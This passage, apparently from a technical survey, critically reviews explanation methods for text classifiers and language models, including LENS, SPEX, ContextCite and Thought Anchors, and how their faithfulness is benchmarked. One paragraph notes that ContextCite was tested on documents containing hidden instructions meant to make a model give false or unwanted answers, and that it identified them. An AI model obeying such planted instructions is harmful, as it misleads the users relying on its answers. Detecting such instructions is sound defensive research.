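| Anchor | "read" and "movie", or "read" and "book" | All words except "watched" |
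| Estimated precision of the anchor | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Words had to be replaced with "plate" rather than the unknown-word symbol because the network scored that symbol as positive. It would have classified a text made only of those symbols as positive, so the empty set of original words would have sufficed for the prediction. With "plate" as the replacement, LENS found that every word except "book" was needed for the mistaken prediction.

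That result depends heavily on the filler. With a single filler word, each set of original words produces exactly one text, so its PS is either 0 or 1, and the calculation can't average out a peculiar effect of "plate". Watson and colleagues report no results with another neutral word, though testing one would have taken little computation for a sentence with only 16 copies.

The comparison with Anchors has a similar problem. The paper's text gives the anchor as "read" and "book", but its table gives "read" and "movie". If the table is right, LENS's results imply that replacing "forget" with "plate" makes the prediction negative. An anchor of "read" and "movie" would then have a precision of only 1/2 if each of the other words had an even chance of becoming "plate". For "read" and "book" it would be 1/4. The estimate of 0.94 must come from different replacements, and this difference, rather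 than a better search, may explain why the two methods disagree.

LENS showed that the prediction for the Verhoeven sentence was brittle. Watson and colleagues write that changing almost any word would reverse it, although their table lists only four of the seven words. They also present "choose" or "even" as a more concise explanation than the six-word anchor.

But the two directions of replacement give results that are hard to combine. Replacing only "better" makes the prediction positive, even though "choose" and "even" remain. "Choose" guarantees a negative prediction only when the other six words are all replaced with unknown-word symbols. A reader would probably take "choose is enough" to mean that the rest of the sentence doesn't matter, which is false. Anchors tests copies in which some of the other words remain, so it needs a longer set. That longer set seems a better guide here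 to how the network treats slight variations of the sentence, although Watson and colleagues criticise such sets for including words that aren't strictly necessary.

The demonstration shows that LENS can run on a neural text classifier and expose a prediction that depends on single words. Two examples can't show how often it finds something useful, particularly when one came from a search among errors. Watson and colleagues didn't try the method on a long text or ask any users to interpret the sets.

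They had also removed stopwords, common words that programs often discard as uninformative, using a list from the NLTK programming library. The tutorial *Stop words with NLTK* prints a version of this list, which includes "not", "no" and "nor". With that list, "not bad" would reach the network as "bad", and no explanation could mention "not". The list also includes "you", yet "you" survived in the Verhoeven sentence, possibly because the program removed stopwords before lowercasing the text and so missed "You" at the start. If so, it would still have removed "not" from the middle of a sentence. The demonstration is therefore poor evidence about negation, the usual example of why sets of words are better than separate weights.

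### The theorems and their price

Watson and colleagues prove that LENS lists all the τ-minimal sets and no others. This first theorem assumes a finite collection of candidate sets, exact values of PS for all of them, and a transitive ranking that is also complete, meaning it can compare any two sets. The ranking in the film-review experiment isn't complete, because neither "not" nor "bad" is part of the other, but the proof seems to need only transitivity. With a single filler, one query per set gives the exact value of PS.

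When the replacements vary, LENS has to estimate each PS from a sample. It accepts a set only if a statistical test indicates that the set's PS exceeds τ. The second theorem states that no other method with the same false positive rate finds more of the τ-minimal sets.

That theorem doesn't appear to cover one kind of error. Suppose "superb" has a true PS slightly above τ, but an unlucky sample makes it fail the test. LENS then tests larger sets and may accept the pair "superb" and "film" as minimal, although "superb" alone was enough. The pair is sufficient, so accepting it as sufficient is correct. The error is missing the smaller set, and the stated rate of false positives doesn't limit how often that happens.

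To be complete, the method may have to examine every subset of the words, which means 1,024 subsets for a ten-word sentence. It can skip any set that contains one already on the list, but it must still test other sets whose parts failed, because "not" and "bad" suffice together even though neither does alone. Anchors saves queries by keeping only ten candidates at each step, but it can discard a word that would have been useful in combination with another.

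Watson and colleagues compared the two methods on a table of German loan applicants, using a classifier made of many decision trees. They set the threshold τ to 0.9 and explained 100 predictions. Anchors fell short of the threshold in 14% of cases, and LENS never did.

This is weaker evidence against Anchors than it looks. They ran it with δ = 0.1, the program's default, which allows each anchor a 10% chance of missing the threshold. If the misses were independent, 100 anchors would include 14 or more misses about one time in eight. They acknowledge in their appendix that a lower δ might give results comparable to LENS's. They also say there that Ribeiro and colleagues used the default settings in their own experiments, but the Anchors paper reports δ = 0.05.

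Another comparison, on the loan data and spam emails, was between SHAP's top-ranked variables and the best LENS set of the same size. The LENS sets had a higher PS at every size from one to nine. This was almost bound to happen, because LENS chose its sets by PS and SHAP didn't. The result is still a useful warning that the three variables with the largest weights needn't be the three that best preserve a prediction.

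### Sets that are both sufficient and necessary

A small sufficient set can leave out words that matter. In "superb, wonderful", the word "superb" is enough by itself, so an explanation may omit "wonderful" even though it would also have been enough. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) proposes searching for one small set that is both sufficient and necessary. It measures both properties with probabilities, which removes the need for a cut-off.

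For a set S, the sufficiency gap is the distance between the original output and v(S), the average output when only S stays. The necessity gap is the distance between the average output when S is missing and the average output when everything is missing. The method looks for a set of limited size with the lowest value of

α × (sufficiency gap) + (1 − α) × (necessity gap),

where the user chooses α between 0 and 1. If the lowest value is ε, the sufficiency gap is at most ε/α and the necessity gap at most ε/(1 − α).

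Suppose the classifier's output is 0.9 for "superb, wonderful", 0.9 for either word alone, and 0.4 for the empty text. "Superb" has a sufficiency gap of 0 but a necessity gap of 0.5, because removing it leaves "wonderful", and the output stays at 0.9. Both gaps are 0 for the pair. With α = 0.5, "superb" scores 0.25 and the pair scores 0, so the method chooses the pair if the user allows two words.

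*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* also defines a stronger kind of sufficiency, in which a set must stay sufficient no matter which other parts of the input are restored. "Choose" in the Verhoeven sentence would fail this condition, since the network changed its prediction when every word except "better" was present. Checking the condition takes many more queries, because it means testing every larger set containing the original. Even finding the best sufficient set of a given size is NP-hard for general classifiers, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Approximate methods exist, but they lack the completeness that LENS offers.

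The definition of necessity has a drawback for words that work against each other. Removing "not" from "not bad" lowers the output from 0.7 to 0.1, while removing "bad" lowers it only to 0.3. The empty text scores 0.4, so the necessity gap is 0.3 for "not" and 0.1 for "bad". With a tolerance of 0.1, "bad" counts as necessary and "not" doesn't, even though removing "not" lowers the output more. The experiments used tables, brain scans and photographs of faces, so they don't show how often this would happen with text.

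## Words, sentences or longer passages as units

Every extra unit doubles the number of possible sets, so Watson and colleagues kept to sentences of at most ten words. Larger units make longer texts manageable, but they locate the evidence less precisely. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a negative film review. LIME gives the largest weight to "worst" when the units are words, and to a sentence calling an actor "one of the worst villains i have ever seen in a movie" when the units are sentences.

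A reader who sees only the word "worst" can't tell what was worst. The full sentence makes that clear, but it also compares the actor to Rhett Butler and Mickey Mouse, and one weight for the whole sentence can't show whether those comparisons affected the prediction. Rychener and colleagues count the added context as an advantage of sentences. Here it helps the reader understand the review but could mislead them about the classifier, which uses TF-IDF. TF-IDF discards word order, so the classifier can't determine which noun "worst" describes.

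The argument for using sentences as units is stronger for a transformer, because it interprets words in context. A sentence usually keeps together words that act as a pair, like "not" and "bad", but it gets only one weight, which also covers its filler words.

### Fewer units and more natural copies

Rychener and colleagues argue that removing words produces off-distribution texts more often than removing sentences does. They imagine a classifier that judges every natural text correctly but gives the opposite answer if a text has no verb. Removing "was" from "The food was nice" reverses the prediction, so "was" looks important, but only because the shortened text is unnatural.

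To measure the effect on real models, they took 10,000 Wikipedia passages and removed either one random sentence or the same number of random words from each. They then compared BERT's embeddings of the altered and original passages using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one collection must move to turn it into the other. The distance was 8.6 after removing words and 4.1 after removing sentences. These numbers have no natural unit, so only the comparison is informative.

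In a second test, they trained a program to tell altered texts from originals by their embeddings, where guessing would be right half the time. With BERT's embeddings of Wikipedia passages, it was right 81% of the time when five words were missing and 57% when a sentence was missing. With RoBERTa's embeddings, it was right more often, at 86% and 70%. On product reviews, news articles and Reddit comments, the program recognised texts with a missing sentence from RoBERTa's embeddings 76% of the time, so removing sentences isn't always harmless.

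The second test is more convincing because removing a sentence, which averages about 27 words in these passages, leaves fewer traces than removing five words. However, neither test measured whether a classifier makes more mistakes on the altered texts, which is what matters for an explanation.

The other argument for sentences is that they allow far fewer possible copies. The Wikipedia passages average 137.7 words in 5.1 sentences, which allows about 2.8 × 10⁴¹ sets of words but only 34 sets of sentences. Twenty queries would cover 58% of the sets of sentences and practically none of the sets of words. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty for LIME, which has to estimate about 138 weights, not try every set. A few thousand copies may well be enough for that.

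### A benchmark whose correct answers are sentences

Rychener and colleagues tested their sentence-based method, GUTEK, on their own benchmark, *QUACKIE* (2020). GUTEK makes copies of a text, removing as few sentences as possible from each, and fits a linear surrogate without weighting the copies. QUACKIE's classifiers decide whether a passage answers a question. The benchmark takes the sentence containing the answer as the correct explanation, so the texts need no special annotation.

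The main measure is the overlap between a method's top-ranked sentence and the correct one. For LIME, a sentence's score is the sum of its words' weights. The results below are for Wikipedia passages and two models, one trained for classification and one for question answering.

| Method | Copies per text | Overlap, classification model | Overlap, question-answering model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUTEK (sentences) | 10 | 88.55 | 90.53 |
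| GUTEK (sentences) | 100 | 91.38 | 90.53 |
| LIME (words) | 10 | 37.70 | 38.47 |
| LIME (words) | 100 | 58.04 | 69.90 |
| Simple gradient method (words) | none | 74.74 | 91.12 |
| Random scores | none | 24.64 | 25.38 |

GUTEK's advantage is large, but the comparison favours it because the correct answer is always a whole sentence. GUTEK chooses directly among about five candidates, while LIME has to estimate 138 weights and add them up. GUTEK could not have succeeded on a benchmark in which the correct answer was a single word.

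Second, ten copies are very few for LIME, which usually uses 5,000. Ten are enough to remove each of five sentences once and try some pairs, but a regression can't determine 138 weights from ten results. LIME's overlap rose by 20 to 31 points with 100 copies, which is still fewer than the number of words. Rychener and colleagues add that GUTEK also beat LIME with 1,000 copies on a random subset of the texts, so the small number of copies may not explain the whole difference.

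The gradient method also scores each word, and on the question-answering model it did slightly better than GUTEK once the scores were added up by sentence. This shows that adding up word scores can still identify the right sentence, although the method needs access to the network and so can't replace a model-agnostic one. On the classification model, the gradient method did clearly worse than GUTEK. Rychener and colleagues attribute GUTEK's success to both the smaller search and the more natural copies, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

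The benchmark also doesn't fully measure faithfulness. The sentence containing the answer is the right reason to call a question answerable, but a classifier may have used another sentence, such as one that repeats the question's words. An explanation that correctly revealed this shortcut would lose points. The two models were right on only 79% and 82% of the Wikipedia texts, so they didn't always use the answer sentence properly.

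I would therefore read these results as strong evidence for using sentences when queries are scarce and the evidence fits in one sentence.

### Repeated runs and human readers

Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, compared words and sentences as units for SHAP. They used four transformers of the BERT family on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, some of them promotional in tone. They ran SHAP ten times on each text and compared the top quarter of units across runs. For every trained model and collection, the top sentences agreed more across runs than the top words did, by 12 to 67 percentage points.

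Much of this stability arises because a short text has few possible combinations of sentences. SHAP queried the classifier on at least 2,048 copies of each text, enough to cover every combination in a text of up to eleven sentences. For such texts, SHAP can calculate the values exactly and get the same result each time. A long review has far too many combinations of words to cover, so SHAP samples them, and the sample differs from run to run. Stability is useful because users would rightly distrust an explanation that keeps changing, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanation is correct.

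A second test compared two classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Sentences gave more similar explanations than words in eight of twelve cases, but less similar ones for all four models on the Wikipedia articles. Neither result is clearly better, because two classifiers can make the same predictions for different reasons, and a faithful method should then give different explanations.

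Zafar and colleagues also asked paid online workers to label film reviews and Wikipedia articles with the most important words highlighted, the most important sentences highlighted, or no highlights. On film reviews, accuracy was 80% with words, 84% with sentences and 87% with no highlights. On Wikipedia articles, it was 61%, 65% and 62%. They conclude that sentences are significantly better than words, but the differences in accuracy don't support this, because the p-values of 0.03 and 0.10 were above their own threshold of 0.017, adjusted for multiple comparisons. Workers labelled the Wikipedia articles faster with sentences than with words, though times varied widely. The study measured how much the highlights helped with the task, so it provides little evidence about whether either kind was faithful.

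### From sentences down to words

A coarse-to-fine search tries to combine the advantages of sentences and words as units. It scores the sentences first, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores those. In a document of 100 sentences with 25 words each, removing every word one at a time takes 2,500 queries, while removing every sentence one at a time and then every word of the top three sentences takes 175.

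Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, built this search into MExGen, a framework for explaining text that language models write. They adapted LIME and Shapley values so that the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of units. Their LIME variant removes only a few units at a time, which keeps the copies close to the original. Their Shapley variant varies only the units near the one being scored, so it can miss interactions between distant sentences. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies MExGen to three language models with seven or eight billion parameters, splitting only the top sentence of each passage into words.

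The first step can discard evidence that the second step would have found. Suppose a review contains the sentence "Superb acting, dull script", and the two opinions cancel out. Removing the sentence doesn't change the prediction, so the search never tests its words, although "superb" and "dull" both matter. The same happens if two sentences make the same point and the method removes only one at a time. Rychener and colleagues add that the search reduces the number of copies but not the problem of unnatural texts, because the second step still removes words.

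Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed up to 20% of the text, starting with the parts each method ranked highest, and measured how much the output changed. For one summarisation model on short news summaries, MExGen's version of LIME scored 14.7 and SHAP's standard method for text scored 10.7. On a question-answering task, they scored 61.2 and 59.4. Removing one unit at a time within MExGen scored 14.1 on the summaries and 59.9 on question answering, so it achieved most of the improvement over SHAP's method on the first task but less than a third of it on the second. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the coarse-to-fine search, because SHAP's method also groups words. In a survey, 88 machine-learning practitioners showed no significant preference between sentence-only and multi-level explanations.

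### A few strong interactions among hundreds of units

Another approach keeps small units and looks for the combinations that matter. A text of 100 words has about 79 million possible interactions of up to five words, so trying them all is impractical. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, rely on the observation that only a few of these usually have a large effect. Their method starts from a Fourier transform, which writes the output for any set S of kept words as

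f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T),

where the sum runs over all sets of words T. Each coefficient F(T) counts positively if S contains an even number of the words in T, and negatively if it contains an odd number.

For the earlier "not bad" classifier, the coefficients are 0.375 for the empty set, −0.125 for "not", −0.025 for "bad", and 0.175 for the pair. They give the full phrase its correct score of 0.375 + 0.125 + 0.025 + 0.175 = 0.7. Apart from the constant, the pair has the largest coefficient, so a method that searches for large coefficients would find the interaction that LIME and Shapley values do not show.

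SPEX finds the large coefficients without calculating all of them:

1. Query the model on a specially chosen family of 256 masked copies. The results give 256 sums, each of which adds up the coefficients of a different group of interactions.
2. If few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one large coefficient, which then dominates the sum.
3. Repeat the queries with certain words switched, so that copies that kept them now mask them and vice versa. A coefficient changes sign if its interaction contains an odd number of the switched words.
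4. Work out from the pattern of sign changes which words the interaction contains. SPEX chooses the switches according to an error-correcting code, the kind of code that lets a receiver locate errors in a noisy message.
5. Do this for three different families, subtract the interactions already found, and repeat until no more turn up.

The number of queries is roughly 3 × 256 × 5 × log n for n units, where 5 is about the largest number of words in an interaction that the code can identify. The number is high even for 100 units, at about 20,000, but going to 1,000 units raises it by only half.

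Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering collections. They measured R-squared on 10,000 random copies of each text, and SPEX reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% better than methods that give each unit a separate weight. Questions in HotpotQA, one of the collections, require facts from several Wikipedia articles. In one 128-sentence example, the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

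They also gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. In 92.1% of cases, the model wrongly rejected the statement that one should not pull the lever. SPEX found a harmful interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. A test with another vehicle in place of the trolley would have made this more convincing.

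When the units are words, the random copies mask about half of them, so a high R-squared shows that the surrogate predicts the model's behaviour on badly damaged texts. It may describe the behaviour on complete texts less well. This matters less for HotpotQA, where the units are sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) argues that agreement with the HotpotQA annotators doesn't show that SPEX's combinations of sentences are right, because the annotators marked only a plain list of relevant sentences. It also notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

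In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of queries about tenfold by assuming more about the interactions. In 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, they found that when a group of variables interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually do too. If three words interact strongly, for example, the pairs among them usually do as well. On average, over 80% of the interactions formed by removing one member from a large interaction were also among the largest.

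Decision trees are good at learning such patterns because they add one condition at a time. ProxySPEX therefore queries the model on random copies, trains a series of small trees to predict the outputs, and calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to describe the trees' predictions. These surrogates fitted the models about 15% to 25% better than a linear surrogate, whose fit stopped improving as the number of queries grew. The speedup was about threefold for the sentiment model and fivefold for the captioning model, which was less than the reduction in queries.

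ProxySPEX works poorly if a model has a strong three-way interaction but no smaller interactions among the same variables, and SPEX can fail if there are many interactions of similar size. Both papers acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than separate weights. Two hundred coefficients may describe a model accurately but are too many to take in at a glance.

### Turning a generated answer into a number

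A method can easily measure how removing a sentence changes a classifier's output, because that output is a probability. For a language model, which returns text, someone must first choose how to represent the output as a number. This choice affects the explanation as much as the choice of units does.

One option is the probability that the model would write its original answer again. The method keeps the answer fixed, removes part of the prompt and recalculates the probability. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the average

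(1/ℓ) Σ_t log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1), x),

where y_1 to y_ℓ are the tokens of the answer, meaning its words or pieces of words, and x is the altered prompt. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every provider offers. It also measures the probability of one particular wording. If the altered prompt makes the model prefer a paraphrase, the number falls although the meaning hasn't changed.

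When only the text is available, the method can have the model write a new answer and measure its similarity to the original. This handles paraphrases better, but a similarity score may miss a small change that matters, as between "The river flooded in May" and "The river did not flood in May", which share most of their words. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tried a model that judges whether one text implies the other, which is better suited to such cases. If the answer is one of a few labels, as in the trolley example, that label's score can serve as the number, as with a classifier.

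In tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, different measures often ranked the same units differently. Among the measures that need only text, BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of words in the two answers, came closest to the results from probabilities. Survey participants thought BERTScore's explanations were more faithful than those based on probabilities. The researchers infer that having only the text may sometimes be no disadvantage, but the survey measured how faithful the explanations looked, which they acknowledge isn't the same as fidelity.

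### Which passages led to an answer

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies a method much like LIME to the documents in a prompt. Its units are usually sentences. It removes about half of them at random, calculates the probability p of the original answer, and converts p to log(p/(1 − p)). This value has no upper or lower limit, so it suits a linear surrogate better than p does. ContextCite then fits the surrogate with the lasso, which sets most weights to zero.

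In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 copies were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences. An ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 results, but the lasso can come close if only a few sentences matter. Here two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) gives the same justification for using this method with fewer copies than units.

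Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated ContextCite on two language models and three datasets, with up to 1,000 examples from each. Even with 32 copies, it matched or beat methods based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning, and removing one sentence at a time. Its success with a linear surrogate is compatible with the results of SPEX and ProxySPEX, because finding the few most important sentences doesn't require a full description of how they interact. On questions that combine facts from several articles, ContextCite might list the right sentences without showing that the model needed all of them.

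A sentence can lead a model to an answer without supporting it. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a false answer, ContextCite should identify the misread sentence, whereas a search for supporting evidence might find nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used this difference to check answers. They gave the model only the sentences ContextCite ranked highest and asked whether the answer followed from them. This detected wrong answers better than giving the model the whole prompt again.

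The ContextCite paper also tests the method on documents with hidden instructions meant to make the model give a false or unwanted answer. In over 95% of cases, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential sentence. Like the word "Posting" in the newsgroup messages, the hidden instruction is an influence that shouldn't be there, which is the kind the user most needs to find.

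### Sentences in written reasoning

Many language models write out long reasoning before they answer, and a sentence of that reasoning can also be a unit. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences because they are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to mix several steps. The study examined a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten difficult mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each, averaging 144 sentences per solution.

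A simple way to measure a sentence's importance is to interrupt the model before and after the sentence and have it answer each time. By this measure, calculations matter most. But a calculation may only carry out a plan set by an earlier sentence, and the measure misses that plan's importance if the model can't yet answer when interrupted.

Bogdan and colleagues therefore had the model generate, for each sentence, 100 continuations that start just before it and 100 that start just after it, and compared the final answers. Of the continuations that start before the sentence, they counted only those in which the model wrote something different in meaning, since a paraphrase would reveal little. The sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers, which is zero if they are the same. If 80% of the continuations with the sentence end in "19" and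 20% in "20", and the shares are reversed without it, the importance is 0.6 × ln 4, or about 0.83.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four to get 20, which is wrong because the first digit, 6, needs only three binary digits. In the thirteenth sentence, it proposed converting the number to decimal instead, and the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Making the model answer immediately after that sentence didn't reveal this effect, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion. Across the 20 solutions, sentences that stated plans or expressed doubt mattered more on average than those that recalled facts or did calculations.

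Resampling avoids some of the problems with deleting text, because the model writes the replacement and everything after it. It measures a sentence's total effect, including its effect through later sentences. A sentence can therefore score low because the model would make up for its absence later, even if the solution as written depends on it. Bogdan and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't yet deal fully with such cases. Their results had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those from a method that blocks the network's attention to a sentence. This is weak support, although the two methods measure partly different things.

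The method takes a lot of computation, since 100 continuations for each of 144 sentences makes 14,400 per solution. It needs no access to the network's internals, but the user must be able to restart the model from partly written reasoning, which an ordinary prompt doesn't allow. The findings about plans and doubts may be specific to mathematics. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) applied the same kind of analysis to problems whose premises contradict common knowledge, and there the most influential sentences recalled facts or expressed doubt. When the prompt first made the model acknowledge that the premises were counterfactual, plans and calculations became the most influential.

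## What tests on sentiment data show

Film reviews are easy to obtain and suit methods that delete words and add up the effects. When several studies ran the same methods on sentiment and other tasks, the ranking of the methods changed with the task and the network, and sometimes when only the test was different.

### What makes sentiment easy

Many words express an opinion by themselves. "Dreary" counts against a film in almost any sentence, so its weight in one review is a fair guide to its weight in the next. Few words work this way in natural-language inference, the task of judging sentence pairs in SNLI. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical pair: "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". "Empty-handed" contradicts the first sentence only because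 that sentence mentions a stick. A large weight on "empty-handed" could mean that the classifier compares the sentences, or just that it has learned to associate negations with contradictions. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) calls this shortcut notorious. Irony causes the same problem in sentiment data, because the weight on "great" in "Great, another sequel" is no guide to its weight in a sincere review.

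Opinions in a review also tend to add up, which suits a linear surrogate. Bastings and colleagues point out that toxic comments are different, because a single toxic phrase makes the whole comment toxic. Deleting one of two insults therefore changes nothing, as with deleting either word from "superb, wonderful". A question that needs two facts is more like "not bad", where deleting either word reverses the prediction. In both cases, one can't infer from a word's weight how the prediction would change if the word were deleted.

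A modest sample of perturbed copies works fairly well for short texts, such as the film-review sentences in SST-2, which average 20 tokens. With longer texts, the ranking of tokens may still change as more copies are added. Bastings and colleagues used LIME to look for two planted tokens whose order determined BERT's prediction. Going from 100 copies to 1,000 raised the share of planted tokens LIME found from 71% to 77% in film-review sentences, but from 44% to 70% in whole reviews, which are about ten times as long.

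A review usually stays readable with a word missing, as "A dreary, overlong film" does without "overlong", so a change in the output mostly reflects the missing opinion. But removing "empty-handed" from the sentence pair removes the contradiction and changes the correct label, so a lower probability of "contradiction" may only mean that the classifier has labelled the altered pair correctly. Similarly, deleting the clue to an ironic remark can leave a sincere compliment.

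Finally, any fluent reader can judge an explanation of a sentiment prediction. In question answering, a reader can find the passage that contains the answer, but a language model may know the answer without it. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that removing the highlighted evidence had a limited effect with every method tested, because models can write plausible text from memory. The small effect doesn't prove that a method highlighted the wrong passage. With irony, a reader who misses the joke might reject a correct explanation.

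Other tasks can share these properties, and some sentiment tasks lack them. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, replaced words in order of importance until the predicted class changed. These are the averages over four networks of the BERT family:

| Texts | Share of words replaced, KernelSHAP order | Share of words replaced, random order |
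|---|---|---|
| Whole film reviews | 13% | 61% |
| Film-review sentences | 26% | 66% |
| Biographies (predict the profession) | 15% | 52% |
| Financial headlines (positive, negative or neutral) | 52% | 70% |

Biographies, which probably contain many telling words such as "nurse", were about as easy as film reviews. Financial headlines were much harder, although the task is also sentiment analysis. One likely reason is that neutral headlines have no opinion word to remove.

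### Keeping or removing the highlighted words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language tasks, defined two widely used scores. If r is the set of highlighted words and f is the probability of the class predicted for the full text x,

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r),

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone).

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning the classifier becomes less confident without the words the explanation selects, and low sufficiency, meaning those words alone nearly preserve the prediction.

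Repetition lets an explanation score well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness. For "superb, wonderful", highlighting only "superb" gives a perfect sufficiency of 0 but a poor comprehensiveness, also 0, because "wonderful" preserves the prediction when "superb" is removed. Long reviews contain many such repetitions, so good sufficiency is easy to reach but good comprehensiveness is hard.

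DeYoung and colleagues scored the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. They compared LIME with simple gradients and with attention weights, which a network uses to combine its representations of the words. The table gives the sufficiency scores, where lower is better, for the five tasks on which they used BERT.

| Task | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
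| Film reviews | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| Checking claims (FEVER) | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 0.052 | 0.064 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
| Commonsense questions (CoS-E) | 0.217 | 0.226 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

On film reviews, all three methods beat a random order by more than 0.2. On the other tasks, attention and gradients never beat it by more than 0.03, and attention did clearly worse than random on sentence pairs. Testing attention only on film reviews would therefore have been misleading about the other tasks. Poor classifiers may partly explain the weaker results, since the network got fewer than half of the commonsense questions right, but they can't explain the result on sentence pairs, where the network scored 0.96.

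LIME had the best sufficiency and comprehensiveness on six of the seven tasks. Both measures involve removing words, which favours LIME because LIME also relies on removing them.

Atanasova and colleagues got the opposite ranking on two of the same collections, the film reviews and e-SNLI. They masked words in steps of 10%, from none to all, starting with those ranked most important, and measured the area under the classifier's performance curve. A smaller area is better because it means performance fell after fewer words were masked. With BERT on e-SNLI, the area was 38.0 for simple gradients, 48.1 for LIME and 56.1 for a random order. On film reviews, gradients scored about the same as a random order (49.1 and 49.3), and LIME did worse (59.0). The film-review figures are particularly uncertain, because LIME's spread over five training runs was 13.7 points.

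The two studies differ in how they removed words, how many they removed, what they measured, and what they built on top of BERT. Any of these differences could have reversed the ranking.

How LIME compares with gradients also depends on the network. On tweets labelled by sentiment, Atanasova and colleagues found that the two methods scored almost the same for BERT, with 42.2 for LIME and 39.3 for gradients. For a convolutional network, a simpler type that looks at short runs of neighbouring words, LIME scored 65.8 and gradients 35.7.

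### Agreement with human highlights

Another common test compares the explanation with the words that people marked as reasons for the label. This measures plausibility, which *ERASER* shows can differ greatly from faithfulness. On film reviews, attention agreed best with the human highlights, scoring 0.417. LIME scored 0.280, barely above the 0.259 for random importance scores, although it did best on both removal tests. On articles about clinical trials, attention scored 0.506, compared with 0.014 for random importance scores. Yet removing the words that attention ranked highest changed the classifier's output by only −0.002 on average.

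Agreement scores also depend on how much people highlight. In the tweets that Atanasova and colleagues used, people marked about half the words, so scoring words at random gave an agreement of 0.573. In film reviews, people marked about 56 words out of 835, and random scoring gave 0.079. LIME's agreement scores with BERT, 0.745 on tweets and 0.127 on reviews, are hard to compare without these baselines.

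People may also stop marking once they have shown enough evidence for the label, so a method can lose points for highlighting a genuine reason that nobody marked. DeYoung and colleagues noticed this in the film reviews and paid annotators to mark all the evidence in part of the collection. This makes the test fairer, but the test still can't show which of the marked words the classifier used.

### Masking words and training again

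To keep masked texts from being off-distribution, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, trained a new network after every round of masking:

1. Train a network and score every word in the collection.
2. Mask the highest-scoring 10% of words in each text, and train a new network on the masked texts.
3. Score the remaining words with the new network, mask another 10%, and train again.
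4. Continue until every word is masked, and compare the performance at each stage with that of networks trained on randomly masked texts.

The new scores in step 3 account for text that expresses the same opinion more than once. In the paper's example, "The movie is great. I really liked it," a network can still recognise the opinion after "great" is masked. A faithful method should then give "liked" a high score, so the next round will mask it.

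The final score is the area between the random curve and the method's curve, as a percentage of the area between the random curve and the performance with everything masked. Suppose accuracy is 90% with no words masked and 50% with all of them masked. Masking half the words lowers it to 80% if they are chosen at random, and to 65% if they are the half that the method ranks highest. With only these three stages, the areas are 7.5 and 25, so the score is 30%. A score of zero or less means that the method did no better than random masking.

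The study covered eight collections, including bAbI, a set of short artificial stories with questions. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Collection | LSTM, attention | LSTM, Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa, simple gradients | RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 15.7 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| Whole film reviews | 29.8 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 36.5 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
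| Story questions (bAbI, task 3) | 77.7 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, did best on both sentiment collections with both networks. On sentence pairs, it was still the best method for RoBERTa but the worst for the LSTM. On the story questions, it came last for both networks, although its result for RoBERTa varied greatly between training runs. Judged on sentiment data alone, it would have looked like a reliable choice. It also takes about 50 times as much computation as simple gradients.

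The test has a flaw called class leakage. If a method masks "bad" in negative reviews and leaves it in positive ones, the next network can learn that "bad" means a positive review. That network may then perform better even though the method found the right word. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can only make a method look less faithful than it is. It could still change how methods rank by lowering one method's score more than another's.

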